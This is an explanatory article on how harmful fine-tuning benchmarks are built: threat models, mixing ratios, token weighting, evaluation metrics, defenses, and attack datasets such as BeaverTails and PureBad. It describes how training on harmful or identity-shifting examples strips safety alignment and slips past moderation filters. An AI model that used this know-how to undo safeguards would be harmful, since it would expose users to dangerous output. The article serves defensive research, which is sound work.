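# Attack datasets and mixing ratios in benchmarks of harmful fine-tuning

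## What does a harmful fine-tuning benchmark test?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a language model's safety alignment, whether or not anyone intends it. Safety alignment is the earlier training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, or answer them safely, while staying helpful on ordinary ones. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists four papers from October 2023 alone that showed how extra training can undo this alignment, and its table of proposed defenses has since grown to nearly forty entries. To compare such defenses, researchers usually fine-tune an aligned model on ordinary task examples mixed with some harmful ones, then check whether it still refuses harmful requests and whether it learned the task.

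### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model starts out as a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, some of it harmful. Developers then align it. According to Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, they commonly do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, or with supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model example prompts together with the responses it should give. Most benchmarks use supervised fine-tuning for the attack as well. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

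$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log P\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta\big)$$

Here θ is the weights of the aligned model and Δθ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Each of the m training examples has a system prompt s (standing instructions), a user message u and a target response a, and P is the probability that the changed model gives to that response. The loss for a response is the sum of the losses for its tokens. A token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model currently gives low probability.

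The formula does not distinguish harmful examples from benign ones. A provider can align a model by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and an attacker can use the same loss to remove the refusals by pairing similar requests with answers that fulfil them. Huang and colleagues regard alignment as a thin layer over harmful material the model learned in pre-training, so the attack mostly brings that material back. This view fits one of their experiments, in which training Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on one set of harmful examples also lowered its loss on harmful examples it had never seen.

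Many benchmarks compute Δθ with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA takes little compute, which matters to a provider that has to repeat the fine-tuning for every customer.

### Who controls the training

Under fine-tuning-as-a-service, a provider trains its own model on data that a customer uploads, hosts the result, and lets the customer use it through an API. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and says that thousands of organizations have used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. The research setting does not depend on one company, but the early papers attacked this service, which OpenAI is now closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned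 models stay available until OpenAI retires their base models.

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. In the standard threat model for harmful fine-tuning, the provider first aligns a model and then fine-tunes it separately for each customer. Huang and colleagues say the provider does not realign each model afterwards because the alignment data are too large to run through for each request, and because more safety training may reduce accuracy on the customer's task.

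The customer usually controls only the uploaded data. When Qi and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI also let customers choose the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The provider controls everything else, including the training algorithm and its settings, and may inspect or filter the upload. Benchmarks describe the upload with two numbers, the sample count n and the mixing ratio p, which is the fraction of the n examples that are harmful. At p = 0 the upload is purely benign.

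Defenses differ in how much of this control they use. The defender in *Antibody* (2026) has full control of the fine-tuning run. In Akram and colleagues' setup, the defender can act only during alignment, before the customer's data exist, and does not know p. Defending is much harder under those limits, which matters when one method appears to beat another.

*Surgery* (2026) assumes that the provider cannot separate the harmful examples from the benign ones in order to filter them out, and there is some evidence for this. Huang and colleagues tested one moderation model, a classifier that flags unsafe text, and found that it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones.

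The usual threat model also gives the provider two data sets of its own. The alignment set pairs harmful requests with safe answers. The defender's harmful set pairs them with harmful answers, so that the provider can simulate the attack. Huang and colleagues insist that the harmful set must not contain the attacker's own examples, since success against those examples would not show that the defense works against an unknown attack. But the defender's and attacker's examples can still come from the same source. *Surgery* names BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with both safe and unsafe answers, as a possible source for both of the provider's sets, and many benchmarks draw the attack from BeaverTails too.

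Harmful examples can get into an uploaded dataset deliberately or unintentionally. In the deliberate case, a customer plants them. Huang and colleagues propose that the customer does this to frame the provider, whose servers then deliver the harmful answers and who may face the legal consequences. Qi and colleagues assume that the attacker wants to remove the guardrails. In the unintentional case, the customer collected the harmful examples along with the rest of the data and did not, or could not, filter them out. Huang and colleagues think the unintentional case is more common and the deliberate one more dangerous to the provider, but they give no counts.

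The training algorithm works the same way whether harmful examples enter the data by accident or an attacker adds them. But nobody chooses the harmful fraction p in accidental contamination, while an attacker can raise it or select examples that defeat a known defense. A defense that is good enough for accidental contamination may therefore fail against an attacker. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) explicitly limits its results on mixed data to accidental contamination and makes no claim about an attacker who sets the harmful fraction.

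Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and train the model on their own machine. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the open-weight attacker controls the data, training objective, optimizer, learning rate and number of updates, while the defender can act only before release. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable, so a defense also succeeds if the attack leaves the model useless.

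Huang and colleagues argue for concentrating on the service instead because a developer is hardly responsible for users who break their own copy of a model, and because a user with full control can always train for longer. The second reason is a serious technical objection, but the first concerns liability and doesn't address the possibility that someone wants the harmful answers for their own use.

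### What the benchmark measures

After fine-tuning, the researcher gives the model harmful prompts that it did not see in training. The harmful score (HS) is the percentage of its answers that a classifier marks as unsafe, so lower is safer. The classifier is often the moderation model that accompanies BeaverTails. Other papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that the model complies with, as scored by a judge. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, reports ASR on three sets of test prompts.

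Some papers judge an answer by matching strings in it, and others ask GPT-4 to grade it. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. They had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and reported both the average grade and the share of answers that got a 5. HS and ASR are similar metrics, but a model with an HS of 20 and a model with an ASR of 20 may not be equally unsafe.

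Fine-tune accuracy (FA) is the model's accuracy on the test set of the benign task. For SST-2, a collection of sentences to classify by sentiment, FA is the percentage of sentences the model labels correctly. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, it is the percentage of problems for which the model reaches the right final number.

A defense has to preserve both safety and accuracy on the user's task. Setting the learning rate to zero would keep the model exactly as safe as it was, but the model would learn nothing. The opposite failure is harder to notice. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful, with SST-2 as the benign task. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with no defense, reached a fine-tuning accuracy (FA) of 92.70% and a harmful score (HS) of 36.29%, so a provider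 who checked only the accuracy would have thought the fine-tuning had gone well.

The ranking of defenses can depend on the metric. In the same experiment with GSM8K as the benign task, the undefended model had an HS of 23.94% and an FA of 10.90%. A defense called Lisa lowered the HS to 5.86% but also lowered the FA to 9.23%. Another defense, Booster, lowered the HS only to 9.06% but raised the FA to 16.27%. BECON, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, had the lowest HS of the three defenses (3.72%) and an FA of 15.43%. Lisa beats Booster on safety, but a customer who wanted a model that does arithmetic would choose Booster.

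Even HS may combine two properties that can vary independently, how harmful the content is and whether the model openly refuses. Akram and colleagues measured them separately and found that the defense with the least harmful output was not the one with the most refusals. They used ten prompts and a single run per configuration, so this is weak evidence at most.

A low HS in the service setting does not carry over to open weights. When Nguyen and colleagues let an attacker train the BECON-protected Llama-2-7B on harmful data only, the HS rose from 1.00% after five epochs to 27.47% after 20 and 50.21% after 50. They say the method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

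### Where defenses act

Defenses fall into three groups according to when they intervene. An alignment-stage defense changes the safety training, before any customer data arrive, so that later harmful updates do less damage. Booster, for example, computes the loss on the defender's harmful set, simulates one step of harmful training, and penalizes the model for how far that step lowers the loss. A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the customer's training run, for instance by keeping the weights close to the aligned model, mixing refusals into the data, or filtering the uploaded data. Lisa does this by alternating between the customer's data and alignment data. A post-fine-tuning defense repairs the finished model. Antidote, for example, finds the weights that contribute most to harmful output and sets them to zero.

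Huang and colleagues add the pre-training stage, when developers can filter harmful text out of the corpus. Only defenses completed before release are useful for open-weight models.

### Three kinds of risky data

Qi and colleagues sorted the data that can damage alignment into three levels, by how openly harmful the examples are.

Explicitly harmful data pair harmful instructions with responses that carry them out. Implicitly harmful data contain no toxic content. Qi and colleagues wrote ten such examples by hand to teach a model to put obedience first. Examples like these, which give the model a new and fully obedient persona, are called identity-shifting data and are meant to pass a moderation filter. The third level is benign data, ordinary instruction-following collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, which people use to make models more helpful. The customer has no harmful intent, as in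 Qi and colleagues' example of someone who tunes a model into a chatbot for high school students, trusts the original alignment, and takes no precautions of their own.

The standard benchmark, which mixes harmful and benign examples, mainly tests the first level. Researchers asked early on whether a defense that works on one kind of data also works on others. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for a defense: resistance to harmful training, stable performance on a reference data set, continued trainability on harmless data (which they treat as optional), and generalization. To meet the generalization condition, the harmful data used for the defense and the harmful data used in the attack must come from different domains, such as toxic text for the defense and harmful question-answering for the attack. Nguyen and colleagues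 acknowledge that their protection may weaken when the attack differs substantially from the data they used to build it.

Huang and colleagues checked which attacks each defense paper had tested, but did not conclude which defenses suit which attacks. Many papers had tested only harmful data or only benign data, and even papers on the same type of attack used different datasets. Instead, they reason from how the methods work. Alignment-stage defenses that train the model using a harmful dataset should do best against harmful data, because they prepare the model for it. Methods that keep the weights near those of the aligned model should help against both harmful and benign data, since both move the weights. A filter that looks for harmful examples would have nothing to remove from an upload of only benign examples.

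## How is the mixed training set put together?

Many benchmarks follow a recipe that *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) used to test one of the early defenses. The defense, also called Vaccine, is an alignment-stage method that perturbs the model's hidden embeddings (its internal representations of the text) during safety training. This is meant to keep the model refusing when later training shifts those embeddings. The same three researchers and two colleagues also wrote the survey discussed above and the Booster paper, so the method names are the easiest way to tell their setups apart.

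### The recipe step by step

The researchers first align a model. For Vaccine, Huang and colleagues took the pre-trained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs on 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails. They chose settings that brought the loss on these examples down to about 0.01. Vaccine modifies this alignment step, which the undefended baseline leaves unchanged.

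Next they build the customer's upload. They describe it as a sample from a mixture of two distributions,

$$D_{\text{user}} = (1-p)\,D_{\text{benign}} + p\,D_{\text{harmful}}$$

In practice, exactly p times n of the n examples are unsafe question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, and the rest come from the benign task. Every example uses the same template, with an instruction, an optional input and a response. For SST-2, the instruction is to classify the sentiment of a sentence using only "positive" or "negative", so the target response is a single word. For GSM8K, the instruction is the math problem plus a request to think step by step, and the target is a full worked solution.

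The provider then fine-tunes the aligned model on this upload with a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate used for alignment. Huang and colleagues chose the low rate because a higher one increased the damage from the harmful examples without improving task accuracy. That is a sensible choice for a provider, but it also makes the default attack fairly mild.

They merged the LoRA weights from alignment into the model, then trained a new set on the customer's data. When they instead trained a single set through both stages, the undefended baseline's harmful score rose from 55.70% to 58.20% with SST-2 but fell from 77.60% to 70.60% with GSM8K.

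The experiments measure the harmful score on 500 unseen BeaverTails questions and the fine-tune accuracy on 500 test items from the benign task. They also use two other tasks, AGNEWS, where the model sorts news articles into four categories, and AlpacaEval, which has open-ended instructions with answers written by GPT-4. AlpacaEval's instructions have no single right answer, so its "accuracy" is how often ChatGPT prefers the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

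### The defaults, and which ones later papers keep

Vaccine uses p = 0.1 and n = 1,000 by default, but n = 5,000 for GSM8K and n = 700 for AlpacaEval. Training lasts 20 epochs for SST-2 and AGNEWS and 50 for GSM8K, which takes longer to converge. Each weight update uses a batch of 5 examples.

Huang and colleagues focus on low ratios because they think a provider's ordinary screening would catch an upload with a large share of harmful examples.

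The paper reports these defaults inconsistently. The main text gives 5,000 examples for GSM8K, but the appendix gives 4,000. The comparisons across models and tasks are labeled "default setting", yet their SST-2 results for Llama-2-7B are identical to the p = 0.05 results in the experiment that varies n. Recording baseline numbers from those comparisons as p = 0.1 results is therefore probably a mistake.

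*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) keeps the defaults of p = 0.1 and n = 1,000, with 700 examples for AlpacaEval. It reduces GSM8K to 1,000 examples and 20 epochs, the same as the other tasks except AlpacaEval, which gets 100 epochs. It also increases the batch size to 10 and the LoRA rank from 8 to 32, which gives the fine-tuning more parameters to adjust.

Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep n = 1,000, 20 epochs and the low learning rate, but double the ratio to p = 0.2 and use a batch size of 16 for most models. Akram and colleagues depart furthest from the recipe. Their threat model describes a mixture, but their test trains on only 500 harmful examples for one epoch. They list this as a limitation, since a run with no benign examples can't measure accuracy on the customer's task or show whether an attack could go unnoticed.

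The table compares how much harmful training each setup involves. An exposure is one harmful example shown once, so the number of exposures is p times n times the number of epochs. The number of steps is the number of weight updates in the whole run.

| Setup | p | n | Epochs | Batch size | Harmful examples | Exposures | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine*, SST-2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 100 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
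| *Vaccine*, GSM8K | 0.1 | 5,000 | 50 | 5 | 500 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| *Booster*, SST-2 or GSM8K | 0.1 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, SST-2 or GSM8K | 0.2 | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 200 | 4,000 | about 1,250 |

At the same p, the GSM8K model in the Vaccine setup sees 12.5 times as many harmful exposures as the SST-2 model, or 10 times as many if we use the appendix's figure of 4,000 examples. A paper that reports only "p = 0.1" omits this difference.

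### Harmful examples displace benign ones

The recipe fixes the total number of examples, n, and varies the harmful fraction, p. With n = 1,000, the training set has 1,000 benign examples at p = 0, 900 at p = 0.1, and 800 at p = 0.2. Raising p therefore adds harmful examples and also removes task data.

When n is fixed, raising p leaves fewer benign examples, which makes small changes in accuracy hard to interpret. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with GSM8K, the undefended model's accuracy fell from 12.23% at p = 0 to 10.53% at p = 0.25. The harmful examples may have interfered with learning the math, or the model may have had a quarter less math to learn from. Telling these apart would require keeping the number of benign examples constant and adding the harmful ones on top, which changes n and the length of the run. Fixing n does, however, give every run the same number of updates.

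It also makes the number of harmful examples rise with their share of the data, so varying p alone cannot show which of the two causes the damage.

### How much of the training signal is harmful?

The ratio p counts examples, but the loss is computed on tokens, and harmful answers are usually much longer than sentiment labels. If a harmful answer has L_H tokens on average and a benign answer has L_B, the harmful share of all answer tokens is

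$$s = \frac{p\,L_H}{p\,L_H + (1-p)\,L_B}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful answer has 100 tokens and an SST-2 answer has two, one for the word and one for the marker that ends the response. At p = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the 100 harmful answers contain 10,000 tokens and the 900 labels contain 1,800, so about 85% of the answer tokens come from harmful answers. If each label counts as a single token, the share is about 92%. Even at p = 0.01, with two-token labels, the ten harmful answers would make up about a third of the answer tokens.

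GSM8K is different because its answers are long too. If a worked solution also has 100 tokens, harmful answers make up 10% of the tokens at p = 0.1. With 150-token solutions, they make up about 7%.

Whether these shares matter depends on how the training code averages the loss:

- If it averages within each example and then across examples, every example counts equally. The harmful weight is 10% for both tasks, and answer length makes no difference.
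- If it adds up the loss over all tokens, as in the formula from Qi and colleagues in the previous section, the weight follows the token share, about 85% for SST-2.
- If it averages over the answer tokens in each batch, the result lies between these and depends on the batch size.

The last case is a common default in training libraries, and it makes the weight of the harmful data depend on batch size, so two papers could use identical data and still weight the harmful examples quite differently. With a batch size of 5 and p = 0.1, about 59% of batches contain no harmful example. In a batch with one harmful answer and four sentiment labels, the harmful answer supplies 100 of the 108 tokens. Averaged over the run, the harmful weight is about 38%. Under the same assumptions, it is about 57% with a batch size of 10, as in the Booster setup, and 69% with a batch size of 16, as in Nguyen and colleagues'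 experiments.

These shares count only answer tokens. If the code also trains on the prompt, the shares move closer to p, because every example contains the same long template. Token share is also only a rough guide to influence, because a model soon learns to output "positive" or "negative" in the right places, and those tokens then have very little loss and hardly change the weights.

The published scores are consistent with this explanation. In the Vaccine experiments, where GSM8K came with far more exposures, the undefended model had a higher harmful score after GSM8K (68.40%) than after SST-2 (52.80%). In the Booster experiments, where the two tasks had equal exposures, its score was higher after SST-2 (33.70%), where harmful answers make up most of the tokens, than after GSM8K (14.80%). The alignment step and the LoRA rank also differed between the two papers, so exposures and token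 shares may not fully explain the scores.

### Keeping the samples apart

A benchmark uses harmful questions in the provider's alignment and defense data, in the attack, and in the test. No question should appear in more than one of these, and the reason differs for each pair.

If the test repeats questions from the attack, the harmful score is too high because it partly measures memorization. The model has seen each attack question 20 times with a harmful answer, and repeating that answer is easier than complying with a new request. If the test repeats questions from the alignment data, the score is too low because the provider has trained the model to refuse those questions. If the defense data overlaps with the attack data, the benchmark no longer tests the defense against an unknown attack, as the previous section explained.

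Nguyen and colleagues found overlap between the alignment, attack and test splits in commonly used subsets of BeaverTails, a problem they credit Qi, Wei and others with pointing out in 2025. They name the Booster paper among those that use the affected data. In that paper, Huang and colleagues state that the defender's harmful examples differ from the ones in the customer's upload. These claims could both be true if some questions repeat with different answers, since BeaverTails often has several answers to the same question. A check for duplicate question-answer pairs would miss this overlap.

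For their own experiments, Nguyen and colleagues built three separate sets: 4,972 examples for alignment, 4,986 harmful examples for the attack, and 699 test questions from a part of BeaverTails made for evaluation.

Separate samples solve the memorization problem, but they still come from one dataset. The same project collected the questions, the answers share a similar style, and the labels follow the same annotation scheme, so the samples resemble each other even when no two are identical. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues use this resemblance to explain why training on some harmful examples also lowers the loss on unseen ones, the effect described in the previous section.

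The same resemblance can help the defender, because a provider that simulates an attack with one half of BeaverTails is practicing on examples very similar to those in the other half. A low harmful score on disjoint BeaverTails samples is therefore evidence that the defense generalizes to new examples of the same kind, but not that it works against an out-of-distribution attack, in which the attacker's examples come from somewhere else.

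### Which model does the attack start from?

In the Vaccine and Booster setups, the researchers start from a pre-trained base model and align it themselves. This suits alignment-stage defenses because the researchers can change only the alignment step and give every method the same safety data. But this alignment is much less thorough than what a company does before releasing a product, and its quality varies a lot from paper to paper.

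The difference is clearest at p = 0. In both papers, the researchers aligned Llama-2-7B with supervised fine-tuning and then trained it on 1,000 SST-2 examples, none of them harmful. The harmful score was 48.60% in the Vaccine paper and 1.30% in the Booster paper. At p = 0.1, the scores were 55.20% and 33.70%. The attack therefore added about 7 points in the Vaccine paper, where most of the harmful score was present without it, and about 32 points in the Booster paper. Even the model aligned with Vaccine had a harmful score of 43.80% before it was fine-tuned on any customer data.

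The later paper used 5,000 alignment examples instead of 2,000, a lower learning rate, fewer epochs and a different selection of BeaverTails data. Any of these differences could explain the gap. A defense can look weak in one setup mainly because the model was not well aligned before harmful fine-tuning, and how much it improves on the baseline depends on how safe the model was at that point.

Thin alignment can also distort accuracy. In the Booster experiments, the undefended model's accuracy on SST-2, a film review classification task, was 81.54% with no harmful examples in the training set (p = 0) and 91.74% with 5% harmful examples (p = 0.05). Huang and colleagues suspect that the supervised alignment had overfitted, so that the model refused even harmless questions. If so, a few harmful examples raised accuracy by making the model refuse less often.

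An unaligned model is also an unreliable baseline. In the Vaccine paper, an unaligned Llama-2-7B trained only on benign SST-2 data had a harmful score of 34.20%, lower than the aligned model's 48.60%. The unaligned model had learned to answer in single words. When asked how to make counterfeit money, it replied "counterfeit", and the moderation model marked the answer as harmless. A low harmful score can therefore mean that the model has become useless at answering any question.

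The alternative is to start from a released chat model that its developer has already aligned. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, do this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's chat version of the same model. Their defense, GuardSpace, works during the customer's fine-tuning to preserve safety behavior the model already has. They run harmful prompts through the chat model, use the resulting activations to identify the parts of its weights that matter most for its safe responses, and freeze them. The customer's data can change only the rest, and a further constraint is meant to keep those changes from affecting the model's output on harmful prompts.

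A chat model is closer to what a fine-tuning service would offer, and its developer has usually trained it on far more than a few thousand refusals. However, outside researchers may not know what the training data contained, so they cannot be sure that the test questions are new to the model. An alignment-stage defense also has to be added on top of the developer's alignment, which makes it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the defense.

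Scores from the two kinds of starting model are hard to compare. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues report an average harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0% for GuardSpace. AsFT, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, scored 14.4% and 26.0%. Booster, which was tested on the base model in its own paper, had a harmful score of 6.40% and an accuracy of 17.10% on the same task. The accuracy gap between GuardSpace and Booster may be due to the chat model's existing abilities, the amount of training data or the defense itself, and the final scores alone are not enough to separate these effects.

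## Where do the harmful examples come from?

The harmful examples in a mixed training set usually come from one of a few public datasets. These differ in who wrote the questions, which model wrote the answers and how severe the content is. Fine-tuning on some datasets removes nearly all of a model's refusals, while fine-tuning on others leaves most in place.

An attack dataset needs harmful questions paired with answers that comply. The model must refuse such questions before the attack, or there is no alignment to undo. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) present RepNoise, an alignment-stage defense that pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text toward random noise. They tried malicious code generation as an attack but dropped it because the models they started from did not guard against it.

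### What BeaverTails contains

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* to help researchers make models safer. They took more than 28,000 questions in total from Anthropic's red-team data, in which people try to provoke an AI assistant into harmful answers, and Safety-Prompts, which came out of research on Chinese language models. They kept only the opening question from each conversation and added context to questions too short to make sense. The average question has about 14 words.

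Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, wrote the answers. Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more varied. The answers average 61 words, or roughly 80 tokens. Using 80 tokens instead of the 100 assumed in the earlier calculation for SST-2 would lower the harmful share of the answer tokens from about 85% to about 82%.

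The smaller of the two releases has 30,207 question-answer pairs on 7,774 questions, and 57% of the pairs are labeled "unsafe". The larger has 333,963 labeled entries, 55% of them unsafe, but only 99,734 distinct pairs on 16,851 questions, because several annotators labeled each pair. A researcher who samples entries without removing duplicates could therefore put the same pair into the attack set twice, or into both the attack set and the test set.

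More than 70 crowdworkers labeled the question-answer pairs, using 14 harm categories that range from terrorism and child abuse to "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior" and "Controversial Topics, Politics". They judged each question and answer together and marked a pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category, so a harmful question with a responsible answer counts as safe. The same dataset can therefore supply both the provider's alignment set and the attacker's examples.

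Some of the safe answers in BeaverTails are not refusals. Its annotation guidelines told annotators to rank an answer with advice or legal facts as safer than a bare refusal. Rosati and colleagues later derived a variant called BeaverTails-refusal, which Huang and colleagues used as safety data in one of the survey's experiments.

Vaccine, Booster, BECON and RepNoise all use BeaverTails as attack data. Ji and colleagues, who created BeaverTails, also trained the moderation model that many of these papers use to compute the harmful score, and they trained it on the same kind of labels. Any error or oddity in the labels can therefore affect both the attack and the measurement of its success.

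### How reliable are the labels?

For the larger release, Ji and colleagues report that annotators agreed on the safe or unsafe label 81.68% of the time. This allows a rough estimate of the error rate. Suppose that the figure is the rate at which two annotators give a pair the same label, and that each annotator makes mistakes independently with probability e. Then

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.8168$$

which gives e of about 0.10. Under these assumptions, about eight of every 100 pairs that a single annotator marks as unsafe are actually safe.

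The quality checks suggest a similar error rate. The research team checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch if its judgments matched the annotators' on at least 90% of that sample. It rejected every batch in the first two weeks. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

Errors of this size should weaken the attack only slightly, since about 92 of every 100 examples labeled unsafe would still be unsafe. Researchers can also reduce the errors in the larger release by taking a majority vote, which would lower the error rate to about 3% with three independent annotators. Majority voting isn't possible in the smaller release, which has only one annotator per pair.

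The estimate misses errors that annotators share. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. People who apply the same guidelines in the same way will agree on a label even when others would dispute it.

### How severe is the harm in BeaverTails?

The broad definition of unsafe content is a bigger problem for the benchmark than wrong labels. The annotation guidelines cover bombings and human trafficking, but also pranks, swearing, artificially raised prices and strong opinions about politicians or singers. An answer can also count as unsafe because it doesn't challenge a prejudiced question.

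Mild examples probably make weak attack data. An aligned model may already be willing to offer an opinion about a singer, so training on such an example would change its weights much less than training on one that fulfils a request it firmly refuses. Each still counts as one harmful example in the mixing ratio p.

The breadth of the label also affects the harmful score. A moderation model trained on these labels may mark an opinionated answer and a dangerous one as equally unsafe, so two models with a harmful score of 30% could pose very different risks.

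BeaverTails has no severity scale for separating these cases. Annotators ranked the answers to each question by harmlessness, but they agreed on only 60.91% of the comparisons, where random guessing would give roughly 50%. The number of flagged categories is not a reliable measure of severity either, since Ji and colleagues found that a question-answer pair flagged in several categories was not necessarily more harmful than a pair flagged in one.

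The annotators separately ranked the answers by how helpful they were to the person asking, regardless of ethics or law. Unsafe answers can be vague or off-topic, and those from a model as small as Alpaca-7B may often be. Sampling at random from the unsafe pairs, as in the Vaccine recipe, ignores these rankings and will include some unsafe answers that are useless to the person asking.

The harm categories are also uneven in size. Ji and colleagues note that child abuse and animal abuse are underrepresented compared with violence. A random draw of 100 examples may contain very few from the rare categories, so a defense could do badly on those without visibly lowering the average score.

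### PureBad and other data from Anthropic

Qi and colleagues took their attack examples from the same red-team data that supplied many of the BeaverTails questions. They sampled up to 100 conversations and turned each into one harmful instruction and its harmful response. They then checked by hand that every example was harmful and that none appeared in their test set. Later papers call these 100 pairs PureBad.

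PureBad is small, but its examples are more uniformly harmful than those in BeaverTails. Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness grade. OpenAI's moderation API flagged only 21% of the answers, Perspective API 17%, and Detoxify 27%, and all three flagged even fewer of the instructions. A filter can therefore miss most of a dataset that people and a stronger model both judge to be harmful.

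The evaluations of two defenses, Safe LoRA and SPF, include PureBad among their attack datasets. Safe LoRA repairs the weights after fine-tuning. SPF, proposed by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, works during fine-tuning by removing the part of each weight update that conflicts with safety. *Shadow Alignment* describes a similar attack that subverted models from six organizations with 100 malicious examples and one hour on a single GPU.

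HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each example has two answers to a prompt, and people chose the better one. Huang and colleagues list it as a possible source of both alignment and attack data, and recommend it for safety training that learns from comparisons. Its weakness as attack data is that the worse answer may still be harmless. Ji and colleagues also point out that many turns in its multi-turn conversations have little to do with harm or helpfulness.

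The names of Anthropic's datasets are easy to confuse. Ji and colleagues call the source of their questions "HH Red-Team" in one place and "HH-RLHF" in another. Tests of GradShield, a 2026 defense, use a harmful set called RTA, which is also Anthropic's red-team data, but the GradShield paper cites the publication that introduced HH-RLHF. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which files the researchers used.

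### Toxic text, direct requests and test prompts

Rosati and colleagues used the subset of RealToxicityPrompts in DecodingTrust, a collection of safety tests. RealToxicityPrompts contains sentences with toxicity scores from Perspective API. They trained models on 351 examples to continue a passage in highly toxic language, then scored the continuations with Perspective API. The harm in this dataset is the language itself, whereas most BeaverTails categories concern help with harmful acts or harmful opinions. The dataset is therefore one of the few used for attacks that differ from BeaverTails in task as well as source.

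AdvBench comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Huang and colleagues list it as a set of harmful prompts with harmful answers, but the answers are only short openings that agree to the request. In the GradShield experiments, it supplies test questions and prompts that the defense uses to score the training examples.

LAT-Harm comes from a 2024 project on latent adversarial training, a method for making models resist harmful behavior by disturbing their internal activations during training. The dataset pairs harmful requests with harmful answers marked as "rejected", meaning that safety training should steer the model away from them. An attacker can instead use these answers as training targets.

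Other well-known datasets, including HEx-PHI, DirectHarm4 and GSM-Danger, contain only prompts. An attacker would need to obtain harmful answers before training on them, so researchers use them to test a model after the attack. HEx-PHI is the current name for the 330 test instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote. The same team created PureBad, but when a paper mentions both, PureBad is the attack data and HEx-PHI is the test data.

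| Dataset | Questions | Answers | How people or tools judged the harm | Use in defense research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Anthropic's red-team data and Safety-Prompts | Alpaca-7B | Crowdworkers, 14 categories | Attack data for Vaccine, Booster, BECON and RepNoise |
| PureBad | Anthropic's red-team data | AI assistant in the same conversations | Hand check of all 100 pairs | Attack data for Safe LoRA and SPF |
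| RTA | Anthropic's red-team data | AI assistant in the same conversations | No further check reported in the GradShield tests | Attack data for GradShield |
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with an AI assistant | Two answers from the assistant | People chose the better answer | Possible alignment or attack data |
| DecodingTrust (toxic text) | Passages from RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic continuations | Perspective API scores | Attack data for RepNoise |
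| LAT-Harm | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Marked as answers to reject | Attack data for GradShield |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | Short openings that comply | Harmful by design | Test questions and scoring prompts for GradShield |
| HEx-PHI | Usage policies of Meta and OpenAI | None | 11 categories | Test questions for SPF |

### Two names need not mean two distributions

BeaverTails, PureBad and RTA all draw on Anthropic's red-team data. A provider might build a defense with BeaverTails, and a researcher might then attack it with PureBad. The answers in the two datasets come from different models, but many of the questions come from the same pool, and some could be the same. A search for exact matches could miss these duplicates, because Ji and colleagues rewrote some of the BeaverTails questions to add context.

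Testing on PureBad is still harder than testing on unseen BeaverTails examples, because the standard loss trains the model on the answers, and PureBad's answers come from a different model and passed a stricter check. PureBad is best described as a partly out-of-distribution attack. The toxic continuations from DecodingTrust are a clearer change of distribution, since neither the task nor the text comes from the red-team conversations.

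Even datasets with a common origin, such as BeaverTails, PureBad and RTA, can produce very different attacks, depending on who wrote the answers and how carefully the researchers selected the examples.

### The source changes the attack even without a defense

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, testing two sources of explicitly harmful data under the same settings. Its filter estimates how far each uploaded example would push the model toward compliance, then removes the examples with the highest estimates. The relevant comparison here is between the two sources with no defense applied.

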